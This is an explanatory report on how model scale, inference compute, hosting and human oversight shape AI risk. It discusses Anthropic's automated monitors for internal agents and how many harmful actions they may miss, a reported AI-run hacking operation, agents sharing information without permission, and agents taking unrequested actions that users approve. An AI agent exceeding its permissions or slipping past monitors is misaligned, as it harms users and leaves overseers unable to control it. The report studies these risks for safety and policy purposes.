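Running many copies of a model makes some attacks worthwhile that would take a person too long. A criminal who needs a day to study each victim has to choose victims carefully. A thousand copies, even if none is better at hacking than the criminal, can study a thousand small businesses, any of which may have a forgotten password or an old program with a known flaw.

Copies of a model can also share what they learn. GTG-1002's software kept a separate record for each target and saved discovered services, stolen passwords and attack methods in structured files, so another session or operator could continue the work. Once one copy finds a way past a common security product, every copy can try it within minutes. Agents can also share information without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

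Because copies have the same weights, they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance per day of wrongly deleting a folder. If the errors are independent, about ten copies make this mistake on an average day. If the error depends on something all the copies share, such as a misleading software update, there may be no deletions for 99 days and then 1,000 on the hundredth. The average is the same, but a company that can easily restore ten folders a day may not be able to cope with losing 1,000 at once.

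Shared mistakes also make copies less useful for checking each other. If three copies vote on an answer and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are always wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single copy. But one correction to the weights or instructions can fix every copy.

### 30,000 agents at one company

According to Anthropic figures published in September 2026 and reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month.

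Together, the agents made about 370 decisions a second, although each made only about one every 80 seconds, a pace that a person could follow. If people spent ten seconds checking each decision, about 3,700 reviewers would have to be working at any given moment, day and night. Large numbers of copies can therefore overwhelm human review even when no single copy is fast.

Anthropic relies on software for most of its monitoring of agents. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reach a person.

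The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. If every blocked action was harmful and the monitor caught 90% of harmful actions, it missed about 2,400. If most of the blocks were false alarms, it could have missed far fewer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking whether oversight keeps pace as AI takes over more AI research. A regular estimate of how many harmful actions monitors miss would be one of the most useful metrics for this purpose.

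METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This speed-up is far smaller than the number of agents might suggest. METR's estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge this conclusion.

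Estimates also differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an estimate by Anthropic as implying that they would need to work about 40 times as fast, and argues that 5 times would be enough. Under Amdahl's law, these figures correspond to labour taking up 51% and 63% of the original time, respectively, with the rest spent on things like waiting for experiments. A modest difference in labour's share of the time therefore produces an eightfold difference in the speed required. The law is only a rough guide here, because researchers can switch to projects that need more thinking and fewer experiments.

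### What slows a fast model down

A website may accept only 60 requests a minute from one account, no matter how quickly the model can write them. Copies can sometimes get around such a limit by using many accounts, but they can't speed up a bank that settles payments overnight or a cell culture that takes a week to grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's examples of what even a self-improving AI could not speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or holding an election before its constitutional date.

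People are another source of delay. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic and relates this to Amdahl's law. If a person needs an hour to approve a change that an agent wrote in ten minutes, a faster agent will mainly produce a longer queue. The delay is useful when the reviewer catches mistakes, but it also puts pressure on the company to shorten the review or drop it.

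Cost and chip supply limit how many copies of a model can run more than how fast each one runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 analysis that found demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But an attacker with stolen accounts may not have to pay, and a single fast attack needs only a small share of total computing power.

### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders can buy the same speed, and it helps them most at a checkpoint that every action must pass. On Anthropic's internal platform, an agent cannot act before the monitor has checked the action, however fast the agent works. If a check takes two seconds and an agent acts every 80 seconds, the check adds only 2.5% to the agent's time. If the agent worked 20 times faster, it would still have to wait, but the checks would take up a third of its time and the company might be tempted to loosen them.

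This protection covers only agents that run on a platform the defender controls. An attacker who downloads a model's weights can run it without a monitor. The victim must then detect the attack from outside, find out what the intruder has reached, and shut the intruder out without halting its own operations. Software can do much of the detection, but most organisations let only people decide whether to shut down a hospital's network or a payment system.

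In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the operation, using Claude to analyse much of the data. It banned accounts as it found them, so the attackers could not operate freely for all ten days. It also had to notify victims and coordinate with authorities. Suppose a response takes two days of analysis and eight days of notification and coordination. Making the analysis 20 times as fast shortens the response from ten days to just over eight. Attackers who become 13 times as fast, as in the timing example, gain far more from the same technology.

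Defenders have advantages that don't depend on reacting quickly. They can search their own systems for weaknesses before anyone attacks, with full access to the code and as many copies of a model as they can afford. Once they repair a flaw, an intruder can't use it, however fast the intruder is. But someone must write the repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, which may take months at organisations with old equipment or few technical staff.

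The balance also depends on how much defenders spend. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Within AI-driven research, the figure was about 12%. Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that these figures are conservative, because the company counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The figures cover research rather than the protection of hospitals or small businesses, most of which have no comparable budget.

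## Why count computing power separately from capability?

There are five main arguments for counting computing power separately from capability, some much stronger than others. A simpler scheme than the Code's would treat everything that inference compute adds as part of the model's capability. A company could then test the model with a very large token budget and its best harness, record the result, and leave computing power off its list of risk sources.

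### The case for a separate entry

The computing power available to a model can change after release while its weights stay the same. A company that tested its chat model in January might raise the token budget in June, or prices might fall far enough for customers to do it themselves. If the company had listed only the model's capabilities, the list would stay the same and nobody would have a reason to reassess the model. But other things can change after release too. A new harness can improve an old model, and people who download a model can change its weights, and therefore its capabilities, by fine-tuning it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. This argument therefore supports monitoring everything that can change after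 release, including computing power.

Different parties may also control the weights and the computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends it requests, and the person who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. A cloud provider that rents out chips may be another party.

| Situation | Who controls the weights | Who controls the computing power |
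|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chat service | Developer | Developer |
| A customer's agent that calls the developer's model online | Developer | Developer sets the limits, customer decides how much to buy |
| A downloaded model on rented chips | Customer | Customer and cloud provider |
| A stolen model | Thief | Thief and whoever supplies the chips |

Once a model is stolen, its developer can no longer lower the token budget. A cloud provider can refuse to supply chips but can't remove a skill from the model. If a list of risk sources included only capabilities, readers would focus entirely on the developer, who may be the one party unable to help. The argument for counting computing power separately is therefore strong when someone has to assign duties, but it matters much less for the chat service, where one company controls both capability and computing power.

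A third argument is that a test at one budget does not establish the risk at another, as AISI's hacking tests showed. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the extreme possibility that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, though its author isn't sure whether such jumps occur. Even if they do, this is mainly a reason to report the budget with every result. Testers could do that without counting computing power separately, for example by publishing a curve from 1 million to 100 million tokens and calling the whole curve "capability".

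Operators can also withdraw computing power by cutting a token budget, which takes minutes, whereas removing a skill from the weights takes further training and may damage other skills. Counting computing power separately from capability therefore helps identify a separate remedy. Only whoever controls the chips can use this remedy, and it can't undo what the model has already produced. If an agent found a flaw in a bank's software yesterday, cutting the agent's budget today does not repair the flaw or erase the attacker's notes.

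The strongest argument for counting computing power separately is that speed and scale can increase harm without any gain in skill. Suppose a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, and extra reasoning doesn't improve it. A criminal with enough computing power to send a million personalised emails instead of a thousand will still defraud far more people. Better capability tests can't measure this increase in harm, because the model is no better at each task and only does more of them.

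Counting computing power separately lets the word "capability" describe the model alone. If "defrauding a million people in a week" were a capability, two identical copies of a model would have different capabilities depending on how many chips their owners had rented.

### Does the list count one thing twice?

The main objection to counting computing power separately is that every capability score already depends on it, since a model can't attempt a task without any. If a company records "solves 30% of hacking tasks at 50 million tokens" as a capability and "access to 50 million tokens per task" as an affordance, it has recorded much the same fact twice.

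A little notation shows how far the objection goes. Let s(b) be the chance that a model succeeds at a task with a budget of b tokens, using a fixed harness. An attacker who can pay for B tokens in total can attempt B/b tasks, so the expected number of successes is:

N = (B/b) × s(b)

Computing power enters this formula as the budget per task, b, and the total budget, B. A capability score already includes the effect of b on the success rate. No capability score includes B, which affects only the number of attempts.

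In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and 30% of the time with 50 million. With a billion tokens, an attacker could make 500 attempts at the smaller budget, for about 25 successes, or 20 attempts at the larger one, for about 6. A criminal who will rob any small business would choose the smaller budget, even though the model looks less capable there. An attacker who has only one chance at one particular bank would choose the larger. Counting computing power separately from capability therefore double counts its effect on the success rate, but not its effect on the number of attempts.

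Computing power can count as a risk source even though it is harmless without a capable model, because the Code's definition includes sources that contribute to a risk only in combination with others. Models depend on computing power in the same way, since weights in storage can't write a fraudulent email. But we can infer very little about danger from the amount of computing power someone has until we also know which model they run and what they use it for, since weather services and film studios also use enormous numbers of chips.

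Critics can also point out that the boundary between capabilities and affordances is unsettled. The Code's drafters moved scalability from the capabilities to the affordances, and they list the ability to use tools as a capability but access to tools as an affordance. The classification matters because the Code requires companies to define their risk tiers for the four mandatory risks in terms of capabilities. Moving scalability may therefore have made it easier for a company to leave it out of its tiers.

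The best reply to all three objections is that risk sources may overlap, because a checklist is for finding risks, not adding them up. A building inspector's form may have separate lines for old wiring and overloaded sockets, even though both can lead to the same fire. The inspector can strike out a duplicate in a minute, but could miss a hazard that has no line on the form. This reply works when a company is identifying its risks, which is the step where the Code formally uses its list, but not when the company has to estimate how large those risks are, which the Code also requires.

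### Putting numbers on the risk

Suppose a criminal group makes 100 break-in attempts a month with a 1% success rate, then acquires a better model and more computing power at the same time. The table shows the expected number of successful break-ins.

| | 100 attempts a month | 1,000 attempts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (1% success) | 1 | 10 |
| Better model (2% success) | 2 | 20 |

The better model alone adds 1 break-in, the extra computing power alone adds 9, and together they add 19. Summing the separate effects gives 10, which misses almost half of the increase. Starting with both and estimating the effect of removing each one overstates the increase. Removing the extra computing power would prevent 18 break-ins and removing the better model would prevent 10, which sums to 28 rather than 19.

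The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging each change's effect over the orders in which the changes could happen. It assigns 5.5 break-ins to the model and 13.5 to the computing power, which add up to 19. But this split is a convention for sharing out a joint effect, and no experiment could show that it is the true one. It is simpler to multiply. The model doubles the number of break-ins, the computing power increases it tenfold, and together they increase it twentyfold.

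Analysts have only begun to build such calculations into formal risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and related fields. The paper treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, and calls for assessments to connect capabilities with the setting in which people use them. One set of models it describes estimates AI's effect on cyberattacks from four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, the chance of success at each step, and the harm done.

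Computing power is not one of these four, but it could affect at least three of them. A larger computing budget can raise both the number of attacks and their chance of success, and lower prices can bring in new attackers. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. Checking every pair quickly becomes laborious, since 5 quantities form 10 pairs and 10 form 45.

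Assuming that the number of attempts and the success rate are independent can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks a group is equally likely to have a small or a large amount of computing power. With the small amount, the group makes 10 attempts and succeeds in 10% of them, for 1 success. With the large amount, it makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 40% of them, for 40 successes. The expected number of successes is the average of the two, 20.5. If the analyst instead multiplies the average number of attempts (55) by the average success rate (25%), the result is 13.75, which is about a third too low.

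A model can avoid this double counting by including computing power once, as a cause of the other quantities. In a Bayesian network, which represents variables as points and their dependencies as arrows, one arrow would run from computing power to the number of attempts and another to the success rate. Jackson and colleagues say such networks show dependencies well but are hard to fill in, because the tables of probabilities can grow exponentially and experts have little data for their estimates. Computing power therefore still deserves its own place in a quantified model, as long as its "share" isn't added to a capability score that already includes it.

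Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that does add shares. It monitors an AI system while people use it and tries to keep the risk within a set limit. They define risk as expected harm, meaning the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed over all outcomes, and then divide it into three parts:

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

Here, D stands for datasets, H for hardware and M for models and algorithms. Each has its own limit and its own prior, a probability distribution describing the assessor's beliefs about the risk before seeing the system in use. The hardware prior depends on factors such as processing speed, memory, planning depth and the inference budget. Banerjee and Raju don't consider computing power unsafe in itself, and they expect the acceptable amount to depend on the application. For example, a medical system might justify far more computing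 power than a chatbot.

Once the system is running, the monitor compares the system's behavior with the predicted behavior and updates its estimates for all three parts. If the hardware estimate rises too high, the monitor can reduce the inference budget or shorten the context. If the model estimate rises too high, it can switch to a safer model or turn off autonomous tool use. This scheme therefore places tools under "model", whereas the Code groups access to tools with access to computing power.

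Banerjee and Raju add the three parts together, but they don't claim that the parts are causally independent or that behaviour alone can reveal which part is responsible. The rating procedure assigns joint effects to parts, so in the break-in example it would determine where the 9 break-ins that need both the better model and the extra computing power are counted. Banerjee and Raju's guarantee for the total risk also adds an interaction error, ε, to the three limits. If each part covered only its separate effect, ε would have to be at least 9 in the example, almost as much as the two separate increases combined. The hardware prior is useful for recording what an assessor knows about computing power, but the total is reliable only if the rule for joint effects is sound.

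### Why the law counts training instead

The best-known figure for computing power in AI law is the AI Act's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model's training total is fixed once training ends, wherever the model is used, but each task uses its own inference compute, in an amount that depends on whoever sets the task.

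Training a model also takes far more computation than using it for a single job. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text, and running the model takes two operations per weight for each token it generates, plus some more for long contexts. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses about 10²⁵ operations, just crossing the threshold. A job that generates two million tokens with that model takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so 25 million such jobs would match the training run. No user would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations per job, and a threshold on a model's total use would mostly measure its popularity.

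Ansari finds that the EU threshold, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a since-revoked US executive order, and the UK's emerging approach all leave out inference. California's recent AI safety law also uses a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, combined with a revenue threshold. However, leaving out inference affects only which models the rules cover. Once the EU rules apply to a model, its developer is asked under the Code to take inference compute into account. The gap is for models below the training threshold that someone runs with very large amounts of inference compute. The EU's AI Office can designate such a model based on its capabilities, but it has to know about the model first.

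*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of a model's performance, because regulators could otherwise underestimate its impact. But a threshold based on such a measure would depend on what each user does. A developer can calculate training compute before release, but it can't know the most inference compute any customer will ever use.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a different criticism of the threshold, arguing that it can miss smaller systems deeply integrated into critical infrastructure and catch models that took a lot of computing power to train but have little connection to society. They also question why large-scale discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. Counting inference compute would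 not fully answer this criticism. A small model that screens loan applications for every bank in a country might use very little computing power per decision and still treat millions of people unfairly.

### Two places to spend extra inference compute

In Toby Ord's analysis, the implications of inference compute for regulation depend on where developers spend it. They can spend more of it in deployment, to give customers better answers, or in the laboratory, to train the next model. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compares the first phase of training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving the employee more time for each job. The employer pays for the education once but pays for the extra time on every job.

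For the case in which the extra computing power goes into deployment, the February 2025 version of the analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Here, each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute would therefore perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷ (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). It would be below the EU threshold but perform like models far above it.

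Such a model would be expensive to run. In the interview, Ord imagines two further jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each equivalent to using about 100 times as much computing power. If developers achieved them through inference instead of training, a system that might have cost $1 an hour could cost $10,000 an hour. Governments and researchers could then study human-level AI while it was still too expensive to replace many workers, and its effects would spread as prices fell.

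Stealing a model would also become less attractive, because a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every use. In the October revision, Ord adds an exception for someone who needs only a few answers, for instance about how to obtain a biological weapon, and so doesn't have to run the model at scale. Large inference budgets increase the number of models that are good enough for that person.

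The revision is more cautious in other ways too. In the February heading on thresholds, Ord wrote of "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through them, but in October he wrote of complicating it. He now argues that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models with more training also benefit from inference and the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training. He suggests supplementing thresholds with capability tests that assume a large inference budget.

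If the extra computing power goes into training instead, developers can use it to improve the weights. The method that concerns Ord most, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats two steps:

1. The developer gives a model much more inference compute, so that it produces better answers than usual.
2. The developer trains a new model to produce those better answers directly, without the extra compute.

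AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, learned this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games, searching through thousands of possible continuations, and then trained on the results to choose good moves without searching. Within three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it could play at a professional level with no search at all. But a game of Go has a clear winner, whereas a good essay or business plan is much harder to recognise automatically. By October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory succeed with the method for language models, and he thought it might stall quickly.

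Inference used in this way counts as training compute under the AI Act, so it would help push a model over the threshold. Ord writes that the threshold leads to oversight only when the company places the model on the EU market. A laboratory could therefore greatly improve its best model before outsiders knew. The law may be stricter than this suggests, since Ansari cites a legal analysis finding that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. It is still unclear how the Act's duties would work in practice for such systems.

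### Which of the two has happened?

Both have, to some extent, but the evidence for deployment is much better. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests Ord's argument against benchmark results from released models. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. He wanted to know whether inference compute would let developers get around such a limit.

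Ruiloba Portilla finds that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that models with more training score higher with the same number of tokens. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300. He reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude.

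Both figures are less reassuring than Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that the data "slightly undermine" Ord's worry. Ord's factor of 0.7 means that replacing one order of magnitude of training takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude of inference. Ruiloba Portilla reports the same exchange rate, and at 1.2, inference would be an even better substitute. They disagree instead about how far the exchange can continue before extra tokens stop helping.

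The comparison is also rough because it groups models of different ages and designs, so better training methods could explain part of the gap. It also counts tokens rather than computing power, and a smaller model needs less computing power for each token. A cleaner comparison in the same analysis uses two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher on every test. It gained about five times as much as the smaller model from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on another test, tau2-bench. The amount of inference compute needed to make up for less training compute therefore depends on the task.

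Ruiloba Portilla finds no period in which returns stopped diminishing, although the budget at which models reached their best scores generally grew. He measured these trends on questions about long documents and about mathematics, science and other academic subjects. McFadyen and colleagues also found that scores on exam questions levelled off early in most cases, while scores on hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla's results are therefore reassuring about exams but much less so about cyberattacks, which regulators have more reason to worry about.

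Total compute use is weak evidence of how much compute each task takes, because inference also grows when more people use a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a ratio of one part training compute to four parts inference, with the share of inference expected to grow. That share could grow even if each task takes no more compute than before.

The evidence for the laboratory case is circumstantial. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of its o1 model to produce training data for o3. He adds that xAI reportedly spent about as much computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, as on the first phase of training for Grok 4, apparently without a large improvement. Ruiloba Portilla notes that developers increasingly train models smaller than would make the best use of their training compute, and that the cost of reaching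 a given score on a standard set of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year. These trends fit both cases, because small, cheap models are good both for generating training data and for serving millions of customers. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data can't show whether any laboratory has set up a repeating cycle in which each model produces training data for a better one.

If laboratories succeed with distillation, abilities that first required extra computing power will keep being built into later models' weights. An ability that takes one model a hundred times the normal computing budget could be available in the next model at the normal budget. A limit on computing power that kept the old model from completing an attack might then not stop the new one.

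## How do users, oversight and surroundings change the risk?

The same model, with the same tools and computing power, can be much more dangerous in one setting than another. Suppose an assistant that answers questions about medicines occasionally gives ten times the correct dose. In a hospital, a pharmacist checks the prescription and corrects the error within minutes, but a parent alone with a sick child at night may give that dose. The harm also depends on how many people use the assistant, whether its maker can still correct it, and which other systems act on its answers.

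### Hosted or downloadable

A company can host the assistant on its own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download. If the company learns of the dosing error, it can correct the hosted version for every user the same day. It can also publish corrected weights, but nobody has to install them, and the old copies keep working.

Hosting also gives the company a record of what people ask. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than building a model that refuses it, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone. Anthropic could ban the GTG-1002 accounts only because the group was using a hosted service.

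But hosting only delays the spread of an ability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how abilities spread when developers publish a model's weights, thieves steal them or competitors reproduce the model. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Outsiders needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AISI's more recent *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months, based on external data. If that gap holds, a company that keeps a dangerous ability on its own servers gives defenders some months to prepare.

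Publishing weights has benefits too, such as cheaper access and outside research that helps the public hold developers to account. A fair comparison uses marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technology. Narayanan and Kapoor report that they and other researchers found a low marginal risk from open models that detect software flaws, but a substantial risk from open models that make intimate images of people without their consent. They wrote this in March 2024, long before any model could complete AISI's simulated attacks, so the finding on software flaws may no longer hold.

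### A rare failure among 1.2 billion users

Suppose the medicine assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users and makes one dangerous dosing error per ten million user-weeks (one user-week is one person using it for one week). It would make 120 such errors a week on average. With 10,000 weekly users, it would make one about every 19 years.

A trial before release would probably miss the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the company would need about 30 million user-weeks, or 100,000 volunteers for almost six years. A larger user base also includes more people with bad intentions. If one user in a million wants to poison someone, the assistant has 1,200 such users.

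The average of 120 a week is a good guide only if the errors are independent. Two users' errors can have a common cause, such as an update that reaches everyone on the same day or a news story that leads millions of people to ask about the same drug. The variance of the weekly number of errors is then:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Here, N is the number of users, p is each user's chance of an error in a given week, and ρ is the correlation between any two users' errors. If ρ is zero, the standard deviation is about 11, so about 95% of weeks have between 98 and 142 errors. If ρ is just one in a million, the standard deviation rises to about 380. Because the average is still 120 and the number of errors can't fall below zero, many weeks must have few errors and a few weeks must have far more than the average.

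A surge of errors can overwhelm the people who deal with the damage, such as the staff of a poison helpline, as with the copies of an agent that all delete folders on the same day. Correlation between errors also makes their average rate hard to measure, because a company that happened to collect its data in quiet weeks would conclude that the error almost never occurs.

Some effects are visible only when very many people use a system. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, give the example of "algorithmic monocultures", in which people's reliance on the same systems makes their writing and ideas more alike. A harm may also be too small to detect in any one user but large across a society.

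### How closely do people supervise agents?

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, cites earlier interviews that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they still watch the agent and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but not every interruption is supervision. Users stopped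 Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases, and because they already had enough help in 7%.

Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). These figures cover one company's models, and nearly half of the activity was software engineering. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see the rest of its customers' systems, so there may have been more or less human review than it assumed.

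Asking users to approve an AI agent's actions may give little protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate doesn't prove users are careless. The company therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

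An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published these results to promote the automated check, and the testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. People may be more careful with their own files, though the fall over a session suggests that fatigue would affect them too.

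*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. A second group, who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, let through 60%.

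The rules helped so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Some participants may have been happy with an extra action, so not every approval was a mistake.

Yan also tested automated review, which let through about 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than people who approved each action did. Anthropic's check did far better than people, perhaps because a destructive command is easier to recognise than a purchase the user didn't want. Neither study measured losses, but both show that a company can't assume an agent is safe just because a person approves its actions. The company also needs to know how many bad actions that person catches, which it can estimate by planting harmless test requests.

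### Attackers, defenders and fragile surroundings

Deliberate harm also depends on how many people want to attack and how well their targets can resist. Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a framework that divides cyber risk into the frequency of attacks, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss.

Suppose a large bank faces 10,000 attacks a year, each with a 0.01% chance of success. A thousand small clinics have weak defences, but few criminals bother with them, so together they face 100 attacks a year, each with a 5% chance of success. The bank can expect one successful attack a year and the clinics five. If cheap AI agents make it worthwhile to attack the clinics 10,000 times a year, the clinics can expect 500 successful attacks, even if the agents are no more skilled than the criminals were.

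Jackson and colleagues warn that the framework was designed for human attackers whose methods change fairly slowly, so it does not account for AI that rapidly gets better at exploiting weaknesses.

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Anderljung and colleagues note that AI that finds software flaws could help defenders more, provided they repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The balance can therefore differ between targets. The same model may make a software company that updates its products every night safer and a clinic with ten-year-old machines less safe.

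The damage also depends on the target's surroundings. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI harms to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. After a levee broke in the storm, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths, and flood control does not fix those problems.

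Similarly, a hospital with paper records can keep treating patients after an agent deletes its appointment system, while one without them may have to turn patients away. Using the AI can also make its surroundings more fragile. If a hospital trusts the medicine assistant enough to employ fewer pharmacists, it loses the check that made the dosing error harmless.

The Knight essay argues that regulators should start from the harm they want to prevent and map everything that contributes to it. This helps regulators find remedies outside the model, but makes responsibility harder to assign. In a hospital, for example, almost everything contributes to patients' safety. The essay recommends that organisations using an AI system assess the risks of their particular use and bring in outside experts, but a small clinic may not have the staff or money to do this.

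### Failures that spread from one system to another

A model's surroundings increasingly include other AI systems. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" to describe how components from different suppliers affect one another. In its example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."

1. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work.
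2. An outside AI service reads all of this and classifies it as a mental-health crisis.
3. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it to a language model.
4. The language model writes a therapeutic response to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on the employee.

The employee may only have had a stressful day. A test of the language model alone would find nothing wrong, because its response suited the plan it received. A test of the whole chatbot could reveal the false alarm, but it wouldn't show whether to change the database, the classifier or the plan. If an agent at the company's insurer later reads the report, the insurer has no reason to suspect that the "crisis" began as a passing remark.

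Small errors add up across a system's components. If five components each handle 98% of cases correctly, and their errors are independent, all five are correct in only about 90% of cases. Components can also make each other's errors worse, as the database did here, or prevent them, as a good filter might.

Neumann and Singh explain that usually nobody can see the whole chain, because each company sees only the components it manages. Publishing the language model's weights would not solve this, since the software around the model could remain secret. Agents make the problem harder because they can choose services during a task, so the chain may not exist until the agent starts work. The argument is conceptual and the chatbot is an illustration, so the paper doesn't show how often cascades cause serious harm. But it gives companies a reason to keep records that let an investigator trace a case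 from one component to the next.

### Where to test and where to defend

Weidinger and colleagues propose testing AI systems at three levels. For the medicine assistant, a capability test would measure how often it gives the wrong dose. A human interaction test would examine whether parents and nurses notice the error or act on it. At the level of wider systems, researchers would study effects on hospitals and on public trust in medical advice.

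Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the safety tests of generative AI that they knew of in October 2023. Most were capability tests, and three quarters covered only text. Studies such as Yan's have since added evidence on human interaction. Effects on wider systems remain the hardest to test, because researchers often can't observe them until after release.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where people use it. They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that leads the victim to a malicious website. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the website, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They therefore want most defences placed where attackers use the output,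 for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They make exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

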